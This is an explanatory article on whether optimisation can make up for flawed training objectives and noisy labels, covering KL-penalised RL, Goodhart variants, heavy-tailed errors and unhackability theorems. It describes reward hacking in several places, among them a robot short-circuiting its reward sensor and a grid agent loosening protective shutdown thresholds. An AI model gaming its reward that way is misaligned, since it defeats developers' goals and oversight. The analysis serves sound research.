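# Whether optimisation can compensate for flawed objectives and training data in machine learning

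## What flawed objectives and flawed data are, and what it would mean to compensate for them

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program does well on a score called the training objective. This adjustment is called optimisation. For most tasks nobody can write down a score that captures exactly what people want, so developers use a substitute, such as a prediction of which answer a person would prefer or the number of tests a piece of code passes. The data behind these substitutes also contain mistakes. Researchers disagree about whether stronger optimisation magnifies such flaws or whether scale and careful training can make up for them. Most of the recent evidence comes from large language models, the programs behind today's chatbots and software agents.

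### The training pipeline

Developers build a language model in stages, and flaws can enter at each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, some of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Web text includes falsehoods, spam and abuse, and the pretraining objective rewards predicting these as much as predicting an encyclopaedia. Developers therefore filter the data before training, removing documents or tokens they judge to be low-quality or harmful. OpenAI reports filtering for both quality and safety, and Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, reports deduplication and classification.

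A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to follow them using example answers, called labels, from people or other models. These labels can be wrong. Researchers call a labeller less capable than the model being trained a weak supervisor.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Here the model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Reinforcement learning reshapes attempts the model already makes. As *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on this stage, puts it, training cannot reinforce an attempt that never occurs. This limit strongly affects which errors do harm.

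The score has two common sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard order as fine-tuning, then reward modelling, then optimisation of the policy against the reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the score comes from an answer checker, which most papers call a verifier. This program or model marks an output right or wrong, for instance by comparing a final number with an answer key or running tests on code.

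*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model that was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained in two much shorter stages on selected text, followed by supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and RLVR. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the stages before fine-tuning took about 47 of 56 days. Developers look for improvements at every stage. OpenAI, for example, credits better alignment in GPT-6 Astra to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of outputs in reinforcement learning.

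### True reward, proxy reward and optimisation pressure

The true reward is a score for what the designer wants, and usually nobody can observe it. The proxy reward is the score that training optimises in its place. Reward models and answer checkers are proxies. Akhbari (2026), in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, notes that systems that automate research optimise an evaluator because nobody can compute the true quality of a piece of research, and that the evaluator is the component most exposed to gaming. In experiments, researchers replace the true reward with a "gold" reward, such as a large reward model or an exact test, which they treat as the truth and withhold from training.

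Optimisation pressure means how hard training or search pushes towards a high proxy reward. The usual yardstick is KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For each output, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

Here π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and y ranges over outputs. The result is zero if training has not changed the model, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

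A developer can apply optimisation pressure without training the model. In best-of-n, the developer draws n outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log n − (n−1)/n for the KL divergence from the original model, which gives a divergence of about 6 nats for the best of 1,000 outputs and about 10 for the best of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same proxy reward, so KL is a poor guide for comparing methods.

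Regularisation is any penalty or limit that keeps training from fitting its objective or data too closely. Stopping training early is a simple form. Another is the KL penalty, under which the policy maximises its average proxy reward minus β times its KL divergence from the starting model. A small β leaves strong pressure to increase the proxy reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that RLHF and RLVR share this penalised objective and differ only in the source of the reward.

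Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Overoptimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward in ways that do not serve the true objective.

### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

How much harm an error does depends heavily on its structure. Exam marking gives everyday examples.

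A tired marker who occasionally ticks the wrong box makes random errors. The chance of a mistake may depend on whether the answer is right, but not on the question or on anything else about the answer. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define random noise in answer checkers this way in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, and note that the error rates stay constant throughout training because the model can't change them.

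A systematic error depends on a property of the input or output, so it recurs in the same direction. For example, a marker whose answer key lists "1/2" might reject "0.5" every time for that reason. This error is fairly benign, since pupils can learn to write fractions. A misprint in the answer key is also systematic, but it affects only one question, and no style of answering will trigger it on other questions.

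If a marker gives full marks to anything longer than three pages, pupils can exploit the error because it is systematic, works in their favour, and can be triggered at will. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, add that the policy must also be able to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, so a loophole that no output reaches does no damage. Their main finding is that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

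### A worked example with three outputs

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example of how the same proxy can help and then harm. A model responds to a prompt with output A or B, with probability 0.49 each, or C, with probability 0.02. True quality is 0.9 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The proxy reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature on which C scores very high, which gives 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C. The worst output therefore has the highest proxy reward, by a small margin.

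At the start, mean true quality is 0.49 × 0.9 + 0.49 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.743.

Now optimise the proxy with a KL penalty. Moving probability onto an output gains its proxy reward and costs β times a quantity that grows with the logarithm of how much its probability has already risen. At the optimum no further move pays, which forces the proxy reward minus β · log(π/π₀) to be equal across all outputs. Rearranging gives the rule:

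new probability ∝ old probability × exp(proxy reward / β)

The rule has a long history. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats it as updating a prior belief, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. Practical training algorithms only approximate the rule.

When β = 0.04, dividing the proxy rewards for A, B and C by β gives 15.5, 12 and 16. Only the differences matter, so we can set A's factor to 1, which makes B's exp(−3.5) ≈ 0.030 and C's exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65. Multiplying by the old probabilities gives 0.490, 0.0148 and 0.0330, which add up to 0.538. Dividing by that total gives new probabilities of 0.911, 0.028 and 0.061, and mean true quality is 0.861. The same steps for other values of β give the rest of the table.

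| β | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimisation | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.190 | 0.038 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0.911 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 0.617 | 0.861 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.768 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 0.310 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| towards 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 | 3.91 |

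Quality rises at first because B trails A by 0.14 on the proxy, while C leads A by only 0.02, so mild optimisation pressure removes the mediocre B while C is still rare. Further pressure then replaces A with C, which the proxy wrongly scores higher. Quality peaks at about 0.86 for β between 0.03 and 0.04, drops below its starting value once β is under about 0.0083, and tends to 0.40 as β approaches zero.

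Meanwhile, the proxy reward goes up in every row, so a developer who watched only that column would think the model was steadily improving. Checking the proxy beforehand would not have helped much either, because it correlates strongly with true quality (0.88) across the starting model's outputs.

Best-of-n produces a similar curve without any training. Mean quality reaches 0.84 with four draws and is below its starting value from nineteen draws on. With a hundred draws it is 0.47, because the candidates then nearly always include C.

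This result depends on C's initial probability of 2%. If C had started at zero, no value of β could have raised its probability, and quality would have climbed to 0.9 and stayed there. The example proves that a useful proxy can become harmful under optimisation pressure, but because its numbers are invented, it doesn't show how often this happens with real proxies.

### Three meanings of "compensate"

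Consider the row for β = 0.01 and ask whether optimisation has compensated for the flawed reward. Quality is 0.784, better than the 0.743 at the start, so in one sense it has. Training on true quality itself would have given 0.90, so in another sense it has not. And the last increase in pressure, from β = 0.04, lowered quality. One result supports three different verdicts, because "compensate" can mean:

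- improvement: the model ends up better than it started, despite the flaw;
- parity: the model ends up as good as clean rewards or clean data would have made it;
- continued improvement: the model keeps getting better as optimisation grows.

Much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from mixing these. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B, an open model, to write short Python programs. The model scored 0.487 on held-out problems before training and peaked at 0.900 when the reward came from exact unit tests. When the reward came from a 4-billion-parameter model guessing whether each test would pass, it peaked at 0.704. The weak checker produced improvement but not parity, achieving about half the gain from exact tests in a single run. Because these are peak scores, they don't show whether improvement continued.

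*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that current methods "cannot yet compensate for poor data quality", but the two papers' results conflict far less than their titles do. Zhu and Kang judge compensation by whether a model trained on flawed data matches one trained on clean data. A mathematics model trained entirely on wrong answers ended 8–10% below the same model trained on clean ones. It did slightly better than before training when given one attempt per problem, but up to 6.1% worse when given several, so whether training improved the model depends on how many attempts it is allowed.

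The outcomes in the title of Egashira and colleagues' paper fit the same scheme. With a delay, the model reaches parity, roughly matching the clean result, but takes longer. With a plateau, it improves but levels off short of parity. With a collapse, the true reward eventually falls, so the model does not keep improving, and in bad cases it ends up no better than it started.

Continued improvement is the hardest of the three to test, because performance can fall late in training even when the reward is not at fault. Plesner and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on exact unit tests, and its score peaked at 0.658 but finished at 0.505. Without a clean run for comparison, someone who saw a similar fall under a flawed checker might blame the checker.

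### The two positions

The pessimistic position starts from Goodhart's law, and its strong form applies even when the measure is well made. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that reducing the many considerations in human aims to a single reward number inevitably gives very different behaviours the same score. A valid proof and a convincing fake, for example, may earn equal marks. Optimisation then favours whichever is easier to produce. It also pushes the policy towards unusual outputs, where the reward model had little training data and is most likely to be wrong. On this view, greater capability makes matters worse because a stronger policy can reach more of the places where the measure fails, and repairing the evaluator may just teach the policy to treat it as something to game. In experiments with a gold reward, Gao and colleagues observed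 true reward rising and then falling, and they discuss a four-part classification of how this can happen.

Several independent arguments support the optimistic position. The first is that random errors average out. Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, at random. Right outputs then earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the reward still favours right outputs, and more samples reduce the effect of the noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a model trained with the rewards for 40% of its questions flipped reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with no flips. The second argument is that a large model can represent regularities and exceptions separately, so scattered mistakes need not distort what it learns from the rest of the data. Some researchers even argue for leaving bad text in the pretraining data. Finally, developers do not have to optimise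 a proxy to its limit. They can penalise KL divergence or stop early, and in the three-output example a moderate β captured most of the possible gain. They can also replace a failing proxy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production RLHF as an ongoing process in which teams repeatedly update the preference data and the reward models.

Both sides can accept the example's arithmetic, and that averaging reduces random errors but not C's advantage, which is the same in every sample. They disagree about whether a policy trained on a real proxy can reach outputs like C, and whether developers can tell when to stop optimising. Choosing β = 0.04 was easy here because the true qualities were given. In practice a developer has to estimate them, by paying people to judge samples or by running better tests, and those judgments and tests also contain errors.

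## Proofs about optimising an imperfect objective

Proofs can establish which kinds of error make further optimisation harmful and how much a developer has to know to stop in time, but they cannot settle whether a particular chatbot will find an output like C, the bad answer that the proxy overrated in the three-output example.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

A proxy can come apart from the true goal in several ways. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

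- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), gets players who are better than average but not as good as their height suggests.
- Extremal: the link between proxy and goal holds over the ordinary range and breaks outside it. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's design limit.
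- Causal: proxy and goal are correlated, but acting on the proxy bypasses or disturbs whatever connects them. A teacher who alters test scores raises the measure without teaching anybody anything.
- Adversarial: someone else responds to the measure for their own ends. The usual example is a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people started breeding them.

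These effects often occur together, and some are much easier to foresee than others. *Embedded Agency* compares the regressional kind to interpolation and the extremal kind to extrapolation. A developer can estimate ordinary noise from everyday data, but those data contain very little about extremes. The three-output example was extremal because the proxy tracked quality well while C was rare and failed once C became common.

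Reward models can also suffer from causal effects, and Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. The researchers did not expect adversarial effects in their 2022 experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate a reward model strategically. They warned that their results might not apply to models that could.

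### Independent noise

The regressional case has an exact formula. Suppose the proxy reward U is the true reward X plus an error Z, that X and Z are independent, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves). Among outputs with proxy reward u, the average true reward is

E[X | U = u] = E[X] + Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) · (u − E[U])

The fraction is the share of the proxy's variance that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error have equal variances, it is one half. An output that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are luck. An output that scores 8 points above average is, on average, 4 points better. As the proxy score rises, the average gap between score and quality widens, but average quality also rises.

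If the true reward X and the noise Z both have variance 1, best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 would give an average true reward about 3.2 above the mean when picking by true reward. Picking by the noisy proxy gives about 2.3, or 71% as much. The noise keeps the result below what a clean reward would achieve, but the result still improves as n grows.

The fraction can't be negative, so this mechanism never makes true reward fall by itself, and a developer who sees a fall needs another explanation. Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, which is right about the gap between proxy and goal but doesn't mean that true reward declines. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, using Bayes' rule to discount high scores. But if every score is equally noisy, discounting leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged.

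### Heavy-tailed errors

Very large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution, and the effect of a KL penalty can depend on this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what the penalty achieves under other distributions of error. A distribution is heavy-tailed, like that of financial returns, if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like the normal distribution.

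Their heavy-tail theorem is startling. Take a starting model whose proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, and choose any target for the average proxy reward, however high, and any KL allowance, however small. Some policy reaches the target within the allowance. To build it, take all outputs with proxy reward above a large number t, and raise their combined probability to c/t. Since each is worth more than t, this adds roughly c or more to the average proxy reward. The cost in KL divergence is about

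(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(U > t) )

Let c be 10 and t be one million, so that the policy produces an output with U > t once in 100,000 attempts. If P(U > t) is 1/t³, a heavy tail, the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. If P(U > t) is e^(−t), a light tail, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats. As t increases further, the divergence approaches zero for the heavy tail but stays near 10 nats for the light tail.

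The resulting policy behaves almost exactly like the starting model, so if true reward is light-tailed, the average true reward hardly changes even as the average proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove a lack of improvement rather than a loss.

If true reward and error are instead both light-tailed and independent, and true reward has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty towards zero raises average true reward without limit. Similar theorems hold when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a proxy threshold, so the contrast between heavy and light tails doesn't depend on using KL divergence. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that the tail of the discrepancy between the measure and the true goal determines the outcome. It distinguishes a weak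 Goodhart's law, where over-optimising the measure is useless, from a strong one, where it does harm.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase the reward and the KL divergence together, which would allow real improvement. A developer can also prevent the problem by capping the reward, but caps have a drawback where the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

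Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, a small one built on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and for Starling also 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random strings. They then searched for strings with extreme rewards. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's own texts, but it was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results give no sign that a model could gain much reward with little divergence. However, the search covered a minute fraction of possible strings, and light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors without proving them.

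### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues observed overoptimisation, which should not happen if reward models have light tails and light tails guarantee improvement. One possibility is that their reward models, which belonged to OpenAI, had heavier tails than the open ones. Kwa and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the independence assumption fails, because outputs that fool a reward model may be worse than average for the same reason that they fool it.

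They also show that the assumption is hard to weaken. One might hope it is enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In their counterexample it does, but only mediocre outputs have noisy scores, while very good and very bad ones have exact scores. The highest proxy rewards then go to mediocre outputs with lucky errors, and true reward levels off instead of growing. (The paper gives its limit as 0. Working through the example gives 1, which leaves the point intact.)

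A small change to the example produces an outright decline. Let true reward follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the proxy be exactly right everywhere except for outputs with true reward between −2 and −1, where it carries normal noise with standard deviation 2. The noise averages zero and has light tails, and the proxy's correlation with true reward is 0.80. Now keep only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold:

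| Proxy threshold | Share of outputs kept | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 2.9% | 1.57 |
| 3 | 0.34% | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.055% | −0.97 |

At moderate thresholds, most of the outputs that pass are good. But an output with a true reward above 4 is much rarer than a poor output that scores very high by chance, and at the last threshold poor outputs outnumber good ones by about 16 to 1. This is ordinary overoptimisation, with no heavy tails and no bias at any level of quality. As in the three-output example, a high correlation does not rule this out, because the harm depends on which outputs have the large errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives a formal treatment that does not assume independence.

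### Objectives that leave something out

An objective can also be accurate about everything it measures but omit things people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where several valuable attributes compete for limited resources and the optimiser's proxy covers only some of them.

Their running example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. Total value is the sum of the four attributes, and users' limited attention caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100.

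Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. If the optimiser trades the attributes evenly, it first reaches a point where all four are at 5 and the total is at its maximum of 20. The proxy can still go higher, so the optimiser continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero. The total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

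In this example the damage stops there because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. The general theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which follows from diminishing returns to each attribute under some technical conditions. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall low enough, then any optimiser that keeps going until it maximises a fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push total value below any given level.

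That last condition matters because a developer can stop early. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other changes also help. If the optimiser holds the omitted attributes constant, every gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because somebody has to know which attributes to hold constant. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy so that it always covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees improvement as long as the optimiser moves slowly compared with the revisions and never reduces an omitted attribute needlessly. If it might do so, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once. Under further assumptions, combining the two changes leads to the best attainable state.

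These are probably the clearest formal results in favour of the optimistic position, and they depend on human attention more than on better optimisation.

### Why a completely safe proxy is almost always trivial

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises what it would take for a proxy to need no supervision. It calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies where the first scores higher than the second on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and improving the proxy score can never reduce the true reward.

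A robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one.

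The proxy stops being safe as soon as the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half earns 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning the kitchen for certain earns 0 on the proxy but has a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises one while lowering the other. They prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some randomised policy, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same value. This is because average reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions point in even slightly different directions, some change raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds when only nearly optimal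 or nearly deterministic policies are available, because those sets also contain every small variation on some randomised policy.

The impossibility result has an exception for finite lists of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to this exception, though the condition fails only in degenerate cases. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan using an inaccurate model of their environment. For these agents, even a finite list of policies does not guarantee safety.

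This is less worrying than it sounds, because the definition is very strict. One reversed pair counts as hackability even if the difference is minute, or if no training run would move between the two policies. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. A looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts, applies only to proxies that correlate with true reward under a reference policy. It counts such a proxy as hackable only if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the reference policy. The proxy in the three-output example is hackable even under this definition.

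### The geometry of divergence and early stopping

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the path that optimisation takes, about which Skalse and colleagues had made no assumptions. They found a geometric reason why true reward often rises before it falls.

A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. For a finite problem, the possible policies then form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. Each reward function corresponds to the direction through this solid in which the reward rises fastest.

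Suppose training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, true reward rises too. Eventually the path hits a face and turns to follow it in whichever direction still raises the proxy. That new direction may point away from the true reward. Each further face forces another turn, slows progress on the proxy, and increases the risk of losing true reward.

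This picture leads to a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle that the developer believes could separate the proxy from the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the current direction of travel. A true reward consistent with this belief could be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees. The proxy improves at cos φ times its maximum rate, so training should stop when that rate drops to sin θ times the maximum. This threshold is half the maximum rate for θ = 30 degrees and 17% of it for θ = 10 degrees.

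Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated problems, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments, with randomly drawn rewards and 30,400 data points in all. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This is because it stops optimisation when any plausible true reward might fall, even if the actual one is still rising.

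The 19.3% figure is not an estimate for language models, because their reward models come from human preferences rather than random draws. The rule's dependence on θ does apply to them. If the developer underestimates θ, the guarantee no longer holds, and the developer can't determine the right value from the proxy's own scores.

### Rewards that the learner cannot check

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) prove that a learner, however clever it is, can't work out where its reward is wrong without outside assumptions. In their example, a household robot discovers that it gets the maximum reward reading by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor. The robot sees only the readings, so it can't tell from them that this one is wrong.

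The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, where every state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r and the corruption differs so that the robot gets identical readings. The robot can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. Regret is how far the robot's true reward falls short of the best possible. If the reward can be corrupted in any way, every strategy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

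Some patterns of corruption are more plausible than others, but Everitt and colleagues show that the problem remains even under strong simplifying assumptions. An agent that uses Bayesian reasoning to correct for corruption can still come close to maximal regret when only a limited number of states are corrupt, most states offer decent rewards and the agent can never get trapped. More samples would not help, because a short-circuited sensor gives the same wrong reading every time.

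Everitt and colleagues examine two remedies, richer feedback and quantilisation. With richer feedback, the robot can learn the shower's value from sources outside it, such as a supervisor's report or stories about how people behave. Enough independent sources can sometimes remove the problem completely. Quantilisation chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. If 990 of 1,000 high-scoring states are genuine, a random choice picks a corrupt state 1% of the time, whereas a maximiser may go straight to one. Quantilisation therefore makes the system safer by weakening optimisation, but only where genuine successes greatly outnumber false ones.

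### How much information a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) derives a minimum for how much outside knowledge is needed when an agent is very capable. In the paper's model, a designer specifies a proxy reward over outcomes once, in advance. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy.

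Marklund and colleagues compare an agent that knows nothing with one that understands its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal. The first, like a robot with an untrained neural network, mostly falls over and leaves the world as it was. The second may rearrange the world completely, and nearly all such rearrangements are bad for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a safety threshold somewhere between these two outcomes, so the danger in their model comes from competence.

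Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the information, in bits, that the proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits ≥ (1/p) · [ V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)) ]

Here V is the safety threshold. The baseline b is the average true reward from pursuing the best goal chosen without knowing what people want, plus half a standard deviation. The attainability p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for that outcome could bring it about.

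If V = 0.5, b = 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bracket is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33 bits. Dividing by p gives about 2.3 million bits.

The bracketed term reflects how hard it is to pick out one safe outcome. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. Marking one outcome as safe is useless if that outcome turns out to be unattainable, so the designer needs a contingency plan that covers about a million outcomes.

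A person who compares two answers supplies at most one bit, so collecting 2.3 million bits would take at least 2.3 million comparisons if nothing else carried information about the true reward. But that many bits would fit in a computer file of under 300 kilobytes. The requirement is much more sensitive to p than to b. Cutting the baseline b from 0.01 to one in a million raises it only to about 9 million bits, whereas cutting the attainability p to one in a billion raises it to 2.3 billion.

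Marklund and colleagues consider far larger numbers, using the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software. Specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, so the theorem shows what the danger depends on but not how large it is.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however few bits the designer can supply, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives a better result than an agent that knows nothing, provided that some of the policies open to an ignorant agent are really better than others. This theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", guarantees that a useful middle level of optimisation exists, but gives no method for finding it and no minimum size for the gain. In a related model, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026),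 in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that the KL budget worth using grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### How far the information bound applies

The most questionable assumption is that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. If they were, knowing that a two-hour blackout is bad would not help predict whether a three-hour one is. Real reward models do generalise between similar outcomes, and they would be useless if they didn't.

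Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into groups and all outcomes in a group have the same reward. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of a whole group. If "the grid runs much as it does today" counts as one group, and a capable agent could achieve it 90% of the time, the requirement drops from 2.3 million bits to 2.6 bits.

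Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, in which case a group is no easier to reach than its members. That seems reasonable for narrow groups but doubtful for broad ones. The outcomes in a broad group are also not all equally good. A group defined by few grid outages, for example, could include a grid where the agent loosened the sensor thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, as it does in the energy-grid example. The disagreement therefore depends on whether a reward model can learn broad categories of safe outcomes that exclude such cases.

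The theorem also assumes that the agent knows nothing specific about the true reward beyond the designer's message. But pretraining text contains a great deal of information about what people like, fear and forbid. If the proxy draws on that text, human comparisons need not supply all the information about the true reward. How much of this knowledge the proxy captures, and how accurately, is an empirical question.

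The theorem also assumes a fixed objective, whereas developers revise their reward models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can turn certain loss into guaranteed improvement if the system changes slowly enough for people to keep up. Marklund and colleagues agree that continual updating should help, but they leave open the conditions under which it would avert catastrophe.

Finally, the agent in the theorem is a near-perfect optimiser that knows its environment and picks the best of all possible policies for the proxy. Today's developers limit optimisation and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen. A frozen system no longer explicitly optimises anything, although it may still act as if it did. Marklund and colleagues name the safety of frozen systems as one of the two main open questions for their theory.

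## Learning from wrong labels: theorems and their tests

Everitt and colleagues' household robot could not detect that its reward sensor was faulty, because the sensor gave the same wrong reading every time. Many labelling mistakes are less consistent, since different annotators mislabel different items, and a model trained on enough of their labels can be more accurate than any one of them. This is the strongest case for the view that training can compensate for flawed data, and it depends almost entirely on how the mistakes are distributed.

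### How random errors cancel

Suppose that every item is either right or wrong, like the answer to a sum, and write r* = 1 for right and r* = 0 for wrong. A labeller who makes random errors accepts a wrong item with probability ρ⁺ and rejects a right item with probability ρ⁻. Wrong items therefore get the label 1 with probability ρ⁺, and right items get it with probability 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

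average label = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) · r*

The factor in brackets is Youden's index, J. Gupta and Joshi use the same formula for answer checkers, and J also scales the learning signal in reinforcement learning.

With perfect labels, the average label is 1 for right items and 0 for wrong ones, a gap of 1. Random errors shrink the gap to J. As long as J is positive, right items still have a higher average label, so training pushes in the correct direction, but more weakly. At J = 0 the labels carry no information, and when J is negative, training favours the wrong items.

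If a labeller flips 30% of labels at random, J is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4. The average label is then 0.7 for right items and 0.3 for wrong ones, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.4. A developer estimating the share of right items must divide by 0.4 to undo this shrinkage, which multiplies the sampling error by 2.5 and its variance by 6.25. With an even mix of right and wrong items, restoring the original precision takes roughly six times as many labels. If 90% of items are right, it takes about 16 times as many, because clean labels would have varied so little. Collecting several labels per item also works, since the majority of 25 independent labels is wrong less than 2% of the time.

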